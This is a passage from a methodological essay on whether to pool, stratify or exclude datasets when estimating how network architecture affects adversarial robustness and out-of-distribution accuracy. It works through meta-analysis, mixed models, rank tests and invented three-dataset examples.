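For the natural images, which have no such records, Salaudeen and colleagues used AI models to caption the pictures and propose differences. The proposals included extreme weather for PACS, whose shifted images are sketches, and X-ray pictures for VLCS, which contains ordinary photographs. They describe this method as inconsistent. They also tried selecting the images least like the training images, as measured by CLIP, a model that places similar pictures close together. The correlations on these images were often positive, so the images that show the opposite trend aren't simply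 the most unusual ones.

The checks provide good evidence that opposing trends exist in the X-rays and CivilComments, but poor evidence that they exist in PACS. The evidence that the subsets correspond to meaningful kinds of image is much weaker. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different examples, while another version says it "often" is. "Can be" is the better wording because it is more cautious, but "artifact" still seems too strong, since the positive trend correctly summarizes that mixture of images.

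### Label noise and misleading features

At least one known mechanism makes models with higher ID accuracy do worse on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined label noise (wrong labels in the training data) with spurious features, which correlate with the label in training but not elsewhere. They coloured MNIST digits so that colour partly predicted whether the digit was below 5, then changed some of the training labels at random. The test digits had correct labels, which were less strongly linked to colour. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but with more noise, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

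The same reversal appeared in satellite images, in tests of more than 400 models with a label noise rate of 0.5. It occurred only when the models fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Stopping training early, penalising large weights more heavily or using narrower networks prevented a perfect fit, and the correlation stayed positive. Network width could therefore affect which trend researchers find.

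A model can't fit a wrong label using the features that really determine the class, so it has to use irrelevant ones. These do little harm on familiar images but make the model vulnerable when they change. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the chance of a shift overturning a positive classification is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = m × (τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

Here m is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, τ and M are the sizes of its smallest and largest weights on them, γ measures how directly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the highest score the classifier gives any image. The result requires C ≤ mτγ. With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the failure rate is at least 22% for 50 irrelevant features and at least 99% for 100. In simulations with label noise, more training data raised ID accuracy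 but led the classifier to use more irrelevant features, so OOD accuracy fell.

Nobody has shown that this mechanism produced the OODSelect subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues didn't measure label noise in the training data, and Sanyal and colleagues used artificial noise, which was extreme for the satellite images.

### A dataset is only one way to group images

The same averaging applies to an architecture effect. Robust accuracy on GTSRB is an average over images, so the slope for depth is an average of the slopes for groups of images within the dataset. Suppose an extra layer added two points on large signs and took away one on small signs, and 60% of the signs were large. The slope for GTSRB would be +0.8, even with a dataset indicator or a separate regression for GTSRB. The OODSelect experiments don't test for this kind of split, because they relate OOD accuracy to ID accuracy rather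 than robust accuracy to depth. But *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that accuracy on a CIFAR subset, CIFAR-10-Neg, falls as ID accuracy rises, so opposite trends can occur within standard image datasets.

Researchers can also group the models. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models on a different task, recognising images from outside the training distribution. Performance rose with ID accuracy among the less accurate models, many of them adversarially trained, then declined very slightly among the rest (a rank correlation of −0.08). A single correlation for all the models did not show this change of direction.

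Teney and colleagues grouped models by a property they knew in advance, the random seed. They took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in this seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every group, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The trend disappeared when they plotted all ten groups together and kept only the models retrained for ten epochs. This was partly because the plot combined the groups, and partly because it held fixed the number of epochs, which had produced most of the trend. The experiment is still useful support for the OODSelect result on Camelyon, since nobody had to search through images to find the trend.

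Claims about groups fixed in advance, such as sign classes or hospitals, need less evidence than claims about groups found by search, but they still need some. If depth had no effect in any of the 43 GTSRB classes, testing the depth slope separately in each class at the 5% level would still give about two significant results by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 89%.

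A researcher who finds groups by search should hold out images as well as networks. The researcher could use half of the images to find a rule, such as "small signs in poor light", and then test it on the other half with networks from families that the search didn't use. Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets, so later studies can treat them as fixed in advance and test new models on them.

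## Combining estimates from a few datasets

A researcher who has estimated an architecture effect separately on each dataset may still want one figure for all of them. Suppose a study fits a line relating robust accuracy to depth on each of three datasets and gets these invented slopes, in percentage points per layer:

| Dataset | Slope | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.89 to −0.11 |
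| GTSRB | +0.4 | 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | +1.0 | 0.2 | 0.61 to 1.39 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Depth lowers robust accuracy on MNIST and raises it on the other two datasets, and none of the intervals includes zero.

### One slope for three datasets

A regression with dataset indicators and a single slope for depth gives a weighted average of the three slopes:

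shared slope = Σ Sⱼbⱼ / Σ Sⱼ, where Sⱼ = Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

Here bⱼ is the slope on dataset j, and Sⱼ measures how much depth varies there. If depth varies equally on all three datasets, the shared slope is (−0.5 + 0.4 + 1.0)/3 = +0.3. With 30 networks per dataset, its standard error would be about 0.13, so the regression would show a significant benefit from depth without showing that depth does harm on MNIST.

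If the MNIST networks covered twice the range of depths, S would be four times as large for MNIST, and the shared slope would be (4 × −0.5 + 0.4 + 1.0)/6 = −0.1.

### Testing whether the slopes differ

Meta-analysis combines estimates after each has been calculated separately. The simplest version, the common-effect model, assumes that all the datasets have the same true slope and weights each estimate by its precision, wⱼ = 1/SEⱼ²:

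combined slope = Σ wⱼbⱼ / Σ wⱼ, with standard error 1/√(Σ wⱼ)

The squared standard error of a slope is the variance of the networks' scatter around the line, divided by Sⱼ, so these weights match those of the regression when the scatter is the same on every dataset. When the scatter differs, meta-analysis gives less weight to the noisier datasets. In the example, every weight is 1/0.04 = 25, so the combined slope is 0.3, with a standard error of 1/√75 = 0.115 and a p-value of 0.009.

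Cochran's Q tests the assumption of a single true slope:

Q = Σ wⱼ(bⱼ − combined slope)² = 25 × (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.49) = 28.5

If all k datasets had the same true slope, Q would average k − 1, which is 2 here, and a value of 28.5 or higher would occur less than once in a million times.

The statistic I² expresses the excess as a percentage:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 26.5/28.5 = 93%

I² estimates the share of the variation between the estimates that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. It does not measure how large those differences are. If the same three slopes had standard errors of 0.8, Q would be 1.78, which is below its 2 degrees of freedom, so I² would be set to zero.

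The heterogeneity variance, τ², does measure the size of the differences. It is the variance of the true slopes, and the usual DerSimonian-Laird estimate is

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ wⱼ − Σ wⱼ² / Σ wⱼ) = 26.5 / (75 − 25) = 0.53

The standard deviation of the true slopes, τ, is then 0.73 points per layer, more than twice the combined slope.

### From these datasets to others

The random-effects model treats the datasets as a sample from a wider population whose true slopes have variance τ². It changes the weights to 1/(SEⱼ² + τ²), which here is 1/0.57 for each dataset. The combined slope is still 0.3, but its standard error rises to √(0.57/3) = 0.436. The 95% interval becomes −0.55 to 1.15, so the effect is no longer significant.

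The smaller standard error supports the conclusion that the average of the true slopes on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 is positive, even though the slopes differ. The larger standard error applies to the average slope over all the datasets in the population, most of which the researcher hasn't tested. A claim that depth improves robustness in general therefore requires the larger one.

Adding τ² also makes the weights more equal. When the MNIST networks cover twice the range of depths, the standard error on MNIST falls to 0.1. The common-effect estimate moves to −0.1, as in the regression, but the random-effects estimate is 0.29.

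The interval from −0.55 to 1.15 is still too narrow, because it was calculated as if τ² were known. The Hartung-Knapp method estimates the standard error from the spread of the slopes and uses a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating that spread. The standard error is still 0.436 because the three slopes have equal standard errors, but the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.30, which widens the interval to −1.58 to 2.18.

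A prediction interval gives a range for the true slope on one new dataset, which can be far from the average. A common formula is

combined slope ± t × √(τ² + SE²), with k − 2 degrees of freedom

Three datasets leave one degree of freedom, so t is 12.7. The interval is 0.3 ± 12.7 × √(0.53 + 0.19), or about −10.5 to 11.1. At either end, ten more layers would change robust accuracy by more than 100 points, which is impossible. The researcher therefore learns almost nothing about a fourth dataset from this calculation.

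Most of that width comes from having so few datasets. Some statisticians use k − 1 degrees of freedom instead, which gives −3.4 to 4.0. Ten datasets with the same standard errors and τ² would give −1.5 to 2.1 with the original formula. That interval would still include zero, but the reason would be real differences between the slopes rather than uncertainty about their spread.

All these intervals also assume that the new dataset comes from the same population as the others. Researchers use MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 because they are familiar and easy to run. They were not drawn at random, so it is hard to say what population they represent.

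### Interactions and random slopes

A regression on all the networks can also let the slopes differ. An interaction between depth and dataset gives every dataset its own slope:

robust accuracy = aⱼ + bⱼ × depth

Software usually reports the interaction between depth and dataset relative to a reference dataset. With MNIST as the reference, the coefficient on depth is −0.5, and the interaction terms are +0.9 for GTSRB and +1.5 for CIFAR-10, each with a standard error of 0.28. The −0.5 is the slope on MNIST, not an average across datasets. If CIFAR-10 were the reference, the coefficient on depth would be +1.0, but the fitted lines would be the same.

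Mixed models instead use a distribution to describe how datasets differ. A random intercept gives each dataset its own baseline, drawn from a normal distribution, but keeps one slope for all of them. In the three-slope example, this model would hide the harm on MNIST, just as dataset indicators do.

A random intercept is also weaker protection against confounding than an indicator, because it removes only part of the between-dataset slope. With n networks on each dataset, it multiplies that slope's weight in the pooled estimate by

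σ² / (σ² + nσᵤ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the networks around their lines and σᵤ is that of the dataset baselines. In the nine-network example at the start, the slope within datasets was +1 and the one between them was −3.67. Take σᵤ as 28 points, the standard deviation of those baselines. If σ were 2 points, the random-intercept model would give a slope of +0.93. If σ were 10 points, it would give −0.25, so the sign would reverse again.

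Centring, which follows Mundlak, prevents this. Like the earlier regression that included each dataset's average depth, it keeps that average as a variable, but it measures each network's depth from the average:

robust accuracy = a + uⱼ + b₁ × (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + b₂ × x̄ⱼ

Here uⱼ is the random intercept. In the nine-network example, b₁ equals the within-dataset slope and b₂ the between-dataset slope, whatever σ is. Only b₁ estimates the architecture effect. Centring doesn't help when slopes differ, and b₁ would still be +0.3 in the three-slope example.

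Letting the slope differ between datasets requires a random slope, which replaces b₁ with b₁ + vⱼ, where vⱼ has variance τ². This is essentially the random-effects meta-analysis carried out in one step. It estimates an average slope and a spread, and the spread is just as hard to estimate from three datasets.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) used a mixed model to combine results from 143 papers and 430 tabular datasets. Generalised additive models add up one smooth curve for each input variable. The outcome was the logarithm of the ratio between the two methods' errors, and each paper had a random intercept. Because the outcome already compares the two methods, this intercept lets the advantage of neural networks vary from paper to paper, much as a random slope would. The study found that neither method consistently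 performed better than the other.

However, the model has no random slopes for sample size or network size, so it assumes that, apart from a trend over time, these have the same effect in every paper. Separate fits for each subject area give some reason to doubt this for network size. Network size had a significant effect on one measure of error in environmental and agricultural papers (p below 0.01) but not in engineering and computer science papers (p = 0.96). But the second group has only about half as many papers, so the difference in significance could come from a lack of data.

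### Partial pooling

A researcher may care more about the slope on each dataset than about the average. Partial pooling moves each estimate towards the average, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, developed a method of this kind for comparing the accuracy of two classifiers on many datasets. When the estimates have equal standard errors, a simplified version gives

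adjusted estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

In the three-slope example, w is 0.53/0.57 = 0.93, so the slopes hardly change, becoming −0.44 on MNIST, +0.39 on GTSRB and +0.95 on CIFAR-10. With standard errors of 0.8 and τ² known to be 0.53, w would be 0.45 and the slopes would be −0.06, +0.35 and +0.62. If τ² were zero, w would be zero and all three slopes would be 0.3, which is complete pooling.

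Corani and colleagues prove that this adjustment reduces the average squared error from SE² to w × SE² when the true average and spread are known. They then simulated pairs of classifiers whose true difference in accuracy was about 0.5 points on some datasets and 2 points on others. The separate estimates had an average squared error of 0.00036, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Partial pooling reduced the error to 0.00017 with five datasets and 0.00012 with 50.

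That is a large improvement, but the formula for a known average and spread would give about 0.00005. Part of the benefit disappears because the model has to estimate both. Even the smallest simulation had more datasets than most robustness studies. The improvement is also an average over datasets. If depth really is harmful only on MNIST, partial pooling makes the MNIST estimate worse by moving it towards the others.

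### Estimating the spread from three slopes

All these methods depend on τ², and three slopes leave only two degrees of freedom for estimating it. In the example, a 95% interval for τ runs from 0.34 to 4.7 points per layer. The slopes would differ modestly between datasets at the lower end, but so much at the upper end that their average would be almost irrelevant.

The estimate can also miss real heterogeneity. If the true τ is 0.2, the same as the standard errors, the DerSimonian-Laird estimate would still be zero in 39% of studies with three datasets, and the Q test for differences between slopes would be significant in only 22%. A non-significant Q is therefore a poor reason to use the common-effect model.

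A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes what values of τ are plausible before seeing the results. Corani and colleagues give every value of τ the same prior probability, up to 1,000 times the standard deviation of the observed differences. Lowering that limit to 100 times did not change their estimate of τ. Such a prior can work well with dozens of datasets, but with only three, very large values of τ remain plausible.

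The table compares a uniform prior for τ with two half-normal priors, which favour small values. With a scale of 1, the half-normal prior gives a 95% probability that τ is below about 2 points per layer. With a scale of 0.5, the limit is about 1. All three analyses use the same slopes and a flat prior for the average.

| Prior for τ | 95% interval for the average slope | 95% interval for a new dataset |
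| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | −7.4 to 8.0 | −15 to 16 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | −0.9 to 1.5 | −2.1 to 2.7 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.1 | −1.4 to 2.0 |

The half-normal priors give much more useful intervals, but the extra precision comes from the prior. Ruling out a τ of 10 points per layer is reasonable, since few networks could gain or lose that much with every layer. The choice between scales of 1 and 0.5 is harder to defend, and it changes the interval for a new dataset by more than a point. A researcher should therefore choose the prior before seeing the slopes and also report the results under at least one other prior.

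A Bayesian model can also give the probability that depth helps. With the half-normal prior of scale 1, the average slope has a 74% probability of being positive, but the slope on a fourth dataset has only a 63% probability. These two probabilities are easy to confuse. Corani and colleagues describe their test as being about the next dataset, but they calculate the probability, under the model, that a given outcome is the most likely one there. That probability can approach 100% even if the opposite outcome remains fairly common.

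### More images and more seeds

Testing on more images doesn't increase the number of datasets or networks in a study. Suppose a researcher tests ten networks on 10,000 images and enters all 100,000 classifications as independent observations in a regression on network depth. With robust accuracy near 50%, the random choice of images gives each network's score a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If scores also vary among networks of the same depth, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the regression's standard error for depth is about four times too small. The unit of analysis for depth is the network, because depth varies between networks and not between images.

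In *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, Kirupakaran (2026) uses the network as the unit of analysis, shrinking ImageNet photographs and recording the smallest scale at which each of 20 architectures kept a set share of its original accuracy. More accurate networks tolerated more shrinking (r = −0.89 between accuracy and that scale). The architectures belong to seven families, so they are not fully independent, but the correlation stayed at −0.845 or stronger when any one family was left out. All the results come from ImageNet, so they can't be used to estimate how the relation varies between datasets.

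Repeated training runs raise the same issue. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained each combination of network and dataset 100 times with different random seeds, 18,600 runs in total. They call a network robust if its accuracy varies little between seeds, a definition that does not involve adversarial attacks. The table gives average accuracy on unaltered images for three residual networks, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets.

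| Layers | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 91.19 (0.22) | 65.66 (0.44) |
| 56 | 92.05 (0.61) | 67.94 (1.41) |
| 110 | 93.56 (0.17) | 70.77 (0.49) |

Variation between seeds matters when a study has only one run per network. If the scores were normally distributed, the 20-layer network would beat the 56-layer one on CIFAR-10 in about 9% of single-run comparisons. For the 56-layer network, the variance between seeds is more than five times as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, so a meta-analysis would give a CIFAR-100 comparison involving that network less weight than a regression would.

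With 100 seeds, chance variation between runs almost disappears from the averages. Lines fitted to them rise by 0.26 points per ten layers on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on CIFAR-100, with standard errors from seed variation of only 0.003 and 0.008. I² is above 99.9%, mainly because the standard errors are so small. (Measured by the share of errors removed, depth has the larger effect on CIFAR-10.)

These slopes come from 600 training runs but only two datasets. The Hartung-Knapp interval for the average slope over a population of datasets is −1.5 to 2.3 points per ten layers, and another thousand seeds would barely change it. More seeds can't substitute for more architectures either, because a hundred runs of one 56-layer network give a precise average for that design, but another 56-layer design could have a different one.

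Runs with the same settings are also correlated. Boquet, Delisle and colleagues measured this in *DECoVaC* (2019) with 9,000 runs of three models on one dataset. They ran each model with two optimizers, ten seeds and 15 configurations of settings such as the learning rate, and repeated every combination ten times. Their mixed-effects model had random intercepts for the seed and the configuration. Of the variance left after allowing for the model, optimizer and rerun, the configuration accounted for 79% and the seed for just over 1%, with the other 19% unexplained.

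The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that belongs to the group, and so also the correlation between two results from the same group. If N results come in groups of m, they carry about as much information about the overall average as

N / (1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation)

independent results. For runs with the same seed and configuration, the correlation is 0.81, so ten reruns are worth about 1.2 independent ones. A researcher with a fixed budget would learn more from trying new configurations than from repeating old ones.

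Cross-validation has a similar limit because its training sets overlap. It splits a dataset into, say, ten parts and trains ten times, leaving out a different part for testing each time. Corani and colleagues use a standard correction that assumes a correlation of 0.1 between the results. For ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation, this makes the standard error about 3.5 times as large as it would be for 100 independent results. Adding more rounds can't reduce the standard error below a third of the standard deviation of the results.

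Even separate datasets may not be independent if they come from the same paper. Doohan and colleagues found intraclass correlations of 0.77 to 0.97 for their three measures of performance. The highest was for AUC, which measures how well a model separates two classes. The AUC analysis covered 111 datasets from 37 papers. By the formula above, those datasets carry about as much information as 38 independent ones, or roughly one per paper.

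Their results also show how unstable variance estimates can be. The intraclass correlation for the root mean square error was 0.27 when they dropped datasets with missing information and 0.99 when they filled in the missing values statistically. Estimates from only three datasets should be even less stable.

### Tests that count each dataset once

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends two rank tests that avoid this kind of false precision. The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test compares two classifiers. It takes the difference in their performance on each dataset, ranks these differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. The Friedman test, for more than two classifiers, ranks them on each dataset and compares their average ranks.

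Extra images or seeds only make the inputs to these two tests more accurate. With three datasets, the signed-ranks test can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/2³ = 0.25, even if one network wins on all three. It needs at least six datasets to get below 0.05. The Friedman test can give a lower p-value with three datasets, because agreement about a whole ranking is less likely by chance. If three architectures rank in the same order on all three datasets, the exact p-value is 1/36, or 0.028. The three architectures that Kunhardt and colleagues tested ranked in the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when fully trained, but with only two datasets the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17.

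Corani and colleagues object that the signed-ranks test treats all differences as equally reliable. It also detects differences that are too small to matter. In simulations with 50 datasets and an average difference of half a percentage point, it gave a significant result about 25% of the time. Their own model estimates how likely the difference on a new dataset is to be within one percentage point in either direction. When the two classifiers were equivalent on average, it correctly classed them as equivalent in about 70% of simulations with 50 datasets. They describe 50 datasets as typical for a machine learning study, but the architecture experiments on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 use at most a few.

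## Whether to pool, stratify or exclude a dataset

A researcher with results from three datasets can pool them into one estimate, stratify them by reporting each dataset separately, or exclude one. The next table compares the earlier cases by design and what a pooled estimate hides or would have hidden.

| Case | What varied | Same networks on all the data? | Pooled? | What pooling hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
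| Nine invented networks | Depth | No | Yes | A gain of 1 point per layer on every dataset |
| elShehaby and Matrawy | Depth | Yes | No | Opposite slopes on network traffic and MNIST |
| Ding and colleagues | Width, pixel values | Yes | No | A change of sign as CIFAR-10 images become more saturated |
| Jung and colleagues | Cell layout | Yes | No | Any difference between datasets in the effect of a design feature |
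| Bosman and colleagues | Network, training method | No | No | A rise in critical ε with depth on MNIST |
| Martin and Mahoney | Depth, training settings | One dataset at a time | Across depths | The trends within each depth on SVHN |
| Jiang and colleagues | Architecture, training settings | Partly | Yes | Opposite signs for 10 of 20 coefficients |
| Salaudeen and colleagues | Model | Yes | Across images | Groups of images on which better models do worse |

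Testing the same networks on every dataset doesn't make pooling safe, since the opposite effects that elShehaby and Matrawy found would still have cancelled.

### What pooling gains

Pooling helps most when each dataset gives only a noisy estimate. In the three-slope example, the standard error is 0.2 points for each slope and 0.115 for the combined slope. If the true effect were 0.3 points per layer on every dataset, a test on one dataset would detect it about 32% of the time, and the combined test about 74% of the time. A researcher who analyzed the datasets separately could find three non-significant slopes and miss a real effect.

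Using several datasets also tests whether a result is general. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 datasets for comparing models on tables that contain text, treats its datasets as a sample from a larger population. Model rankings from two such samples agree with each other less than either agrees with the ranking for the whole population, so their agreement gives a cautious estimate of how well a ranking would carry over to new data. A researcher with dozens of datasets can make this check by splitting them in half, but three datasets are too few.

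In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues measured how much the number of datasets matters when comparing algorithms. They tested ten algorithms that learn to control robots or play games from recorded behaviour. When they drew random subsets of their 57 control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first in 24.7% of subsets of 10, about 15% of subsets of 20 and 10% of subsets of 25. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues found that going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

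Adding datasets helps only if they bring new information. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, argues that benchmark tasks often share data sources and design choices, so adding similar tasks does little to stabilise a ranking. Omi and colleagues found evidence for this when they grouped their control datasets by who or what had produced the recorded behaviour, such as people, scripts or trained programs. Rankings from different groups had an average Kendall's τ of about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. Researchers who already use CIFAR-10 in a robustness study would therefore probably learn more about new datasets by adding GTSRB than by adding CIFAR-100.

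### The benchmark lottery

A combined result still depends on which datasets went into it. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that the choice of tasks can decide which method wins. They rescored about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 sets.

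Leaving out a single task can also change which model ranks first. Dehghani and colleagues tried this on Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs. The second-ranked model came first when they left out a path-finding task, and a model from outside the top three came first when they left out a task on nested lists.

A researcher who chooses the datasets after seeing the results has even more freedom. Roque and colleagues tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing which four datasets to report, a researcher could have presented any one of 46% of the methods as the best, and any one of 77% as among the top three.

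These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem for architecture studies, because a small difference in scores can change the winner. Many of the language models were variants of one design, and Omi and colleagues note that the overall scores of their strongest algorithms were often close. A slope with an interval changes gradually as datasets are added or removed, but with only three datasets, one can still determine the slope's sign.

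Dehghani and colleagues also point out that "better" can mean better on average or better on every dataset, and that the two claims need different tests. They cite Demšar's recommendation of the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for the first claim and, for the second, a method that tests each dataset separately and corrects for the number of tests. In the three-slope example, depth helps on average but not on every dataset.

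### What stratifying shows

Someone who wants to classify traffic signs needs the slope for GTSRB, not an average that includes handwritten digits. Differences between domains can be large. Omi and colleagues found that Conservative Q-Learning ranked last of ten algorithms on the control datasets but third of five on Atari games.

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) report their findings so that differences between datasets remain visible. They split known attacks into components, such as the function an attack is designed to increase and the rule for each step, and recombined them into 576 attacks. They ran these on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and four datasets of phishing websites, network traffic and malware. The study compares attacks rather than architectures, but an architecture study could report its results in the same form.

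Sheatsley and colleagues tested 1,690 claims that one component is better than another under a given condition, which can be a dataset, a type of limit on the perturbation, or the use of some other component. For example, in 99% of paired comparisons on MNIST, ordinary gradient descent was better than a variant that keeps stepping back towards the original input. To limit false positives, they required a p-value below 5 in a million, and 1,536 claims passed.

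Results can depend on both the dataset and how the network was trained. For attacks that limit the largest change to any one input value, the ranking of attacks was almost the same on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it did not carry over to CIFAR-10. Sheatsley and colleagues think this is because CIFAR-10 images have many more values to change. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy loss beat an alternative called the difference of logits ratio in 96% of comparisons on adversarially trained networks, but in only about 51% on networks with standard training.

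Counting conditions brings back some of the problems of pooling. Starting the attack from a random point made it better in 51 of the 83 significant results and worse in the other 32, so the majority alone is not a good reason to do it routinely.

The share of comparisons won is more useful than the p-value. One statement passed the significance threshold even though the better component won only 61% of comparisons. The comparisons also reuse the same networks and data, so they are not independent. A tiny p-value on MNIST is not evidence about another dataset.

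Stratifying also means running more tests, each on less data. In the three-slope example, the p-values are 0.012 for MNIST, 0.046 for GTSRB and below 0.000001 for CIFAR-10. The simplest correction multiplies each by three, which raises the GTSRB p-value to 0.14. Holm's method, which corrects the larger p-values less but also controls the risk of any false positive, keeps all three below 0.05. A researcher should choose the correction before seeing which one gives the better result.

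### Relying on MNIST

Most arguments for excluding a dataset from robustness studies concern MNIST. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) advises researchers to test defences on more than MNIST. On CIFAR, defences that had been tested only on MNIST typically could not produce an accurate classifier, missed even the one-step fast gradient sign attack, or were weaker than the other defences in the comparison.

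When a defence was claimed to be robust on both MNIST and another dataset, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested it only on the larger dataset. This makes sense when trying to break a defence, because one convincing failure is enough. It is a weaker reason to leave MNIST out of a study of whether an architecture effect differs between datasets.

MNIST is very easy to defend against adversarial examples. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), rounding the pixels to black or white made an ordinary network about as robust as an adversarially trained one. The slope of robustness on depth for MNIST at ε = 0.3 may therefore measure little more than how readily deeper networks learn to round pixels.

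Other researchers wanted to keep MNIST. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) finds that the leading defence did little better than rounding pixel values and was highly vulnerable to attacks that limited the perturbation's overall length or the number of changed pixels. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls MNIST "typically a poor choice" for studying adversarial examples, yet uses it to show a different failure, in which networks trained to ignore small perturbations were more likely to keep their answer when a change turned the digit into another one. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) finds that simple defences such as rounding become a disadvantage when a network has to resist several kinds of perturbation, and concludes that MNIST "should not be abandoned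 as a benchmark just yet".

This advice is several years old, but researchers still use MNIST, as Bosman and colleagues did in 2025. The evidence is a good reason to test other datasets as well as MNIST, but it is weak grounds for excluding MNIST from a study that reports each dataset separately. A study that includes MNIST should also test a second kind of perturbation to see whether the slope depends on the attack.

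### Sound reasons to exclude

If a network fails to train, its robustness is weak evidence about its design. A researcher can set a minimum clean accuracy in advance and retrain any network that falls below it. Dropping the failed networks can still mislead. If deep networks fail more often, the remaining results show the effect of depth only among networks that trained successfully. Dropping failures from one dataset also changes the average depth of the networks trained on it, which was enough to reverse the pooled slope in the example with eight runs.

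A measurement is invalid if it doesn't measure robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists tests that expose a faulty attack. A larger ε should make the attack succeed more often. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attack that uses the network's gradients should do better than one that doesn't. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so accuracy can't stay above guessing. If a test fails, the researcher should repair the attack and rerun it on every dataset. Excluding a dataset is reasonable if the fault can't be repaired. Bosman and colleagues had similar grounds for dropping networks whose images the verifier could not process, although the losses were mostly in the harder datasets.

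Scores near the floor or ceiling are uninformative rather than wrong. Omi and colleagues left out tasks that every algorithm they tried could solve easily. They also excluded five datasets with rewards close to zero from their analysis but still published the results for those datasets. Both exclusions depended on the data or on how all the algorithms did, not on which algorithm won. In a robustness study, the researcher should try another ε before excluding a dataset, because one at its floor at 8/255 may be informative at 2/255. If only the deepest networks score near 100%, the dataset should not be excluded for that reason, because their high scores are part of the effect.

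Fixing a rule beforehand keeps the results from influencing the choice, but the rule can still be a poor one. For example, a researcher might include only datasets on which networks reach 99% clean accuracy, as a quality check. This rule would keep MNIST and GTSRB but drop CIFAR-10, which changes the answer in the three-slope example.

### Dropping one dataset at a time

The slopes are −0.5 on MNIST, +0.4 on GTSRB and +1.0 on CIFAR-10, with equal standard errors. Each row of the table shows the average slope for two of the datasets, with the third left out. The intervals apply only to the datasets included.

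| Dataset left out | Average slope | 95% interval | p-value for a difference between the remaining slopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +0.30 | 0.07 to 0.53 | below 0.001 |
| MNIST | +0.70 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.03 |
| GTSRB | +0.25 | −0.03 to 0.53 | below 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.05 | −0.33 to 0.23 | 0.001 |

Researchers could exclude a dataset to support what they already believe about deeper networks, and give a plausible reason for doing so. Dropping MNIST because it is too easy would more than double the reported benefit of depth, while dropping CIFAR-10 because clean accuracy on it is too low would leave no effect to report. Even without MNIST, the results are inconsistent, because the slopes on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 differ by more than chance would easily explain.

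Removing a dataset because its slope differs from the others biases the average even if the true slopes are all the same. Suppose depth has no effect on any of the three datasets. Dropping the one with the lowest estimated slope would raise the average by 0.085 points per layer, and about 6% of studies would find a significant benefit instead of the expected 2.5%. The bias is much larger when the true effects differ, because the omitted dataset is then evidence that depth can do harm.

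*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows that selecting datasets can make a poor method look good. The researchers invented a deliberately foolish method that compares two time series after discarding the first quarter of each. It was no improvement over the baseline across the full archive, but it beat the baseline on all 20 datasets they selected. They note that an outsider can't tell whether researchers chose their datasets before or after seeing the results.

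Researchers often have the opportunity to select favourable datasets. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reviewed 28 studies of methods for choosing input variables and found that the number of datasets per study ranged from 2 to 19. This doesn't prove that anyone selected favourable ones, since limited computing time could also explain a small number.

Leaving out each dataset in turn is a useful check when the researcher reports the result of every omission. Here it shows that the positive average depends on CIFAR-10, but it can't show which dataset, if any, is wrong.

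### Making the decision in order

The order of the steps matters because a researcher who starts with the combined estimate will be tempted to adjust the datasets until that estimate looks right.

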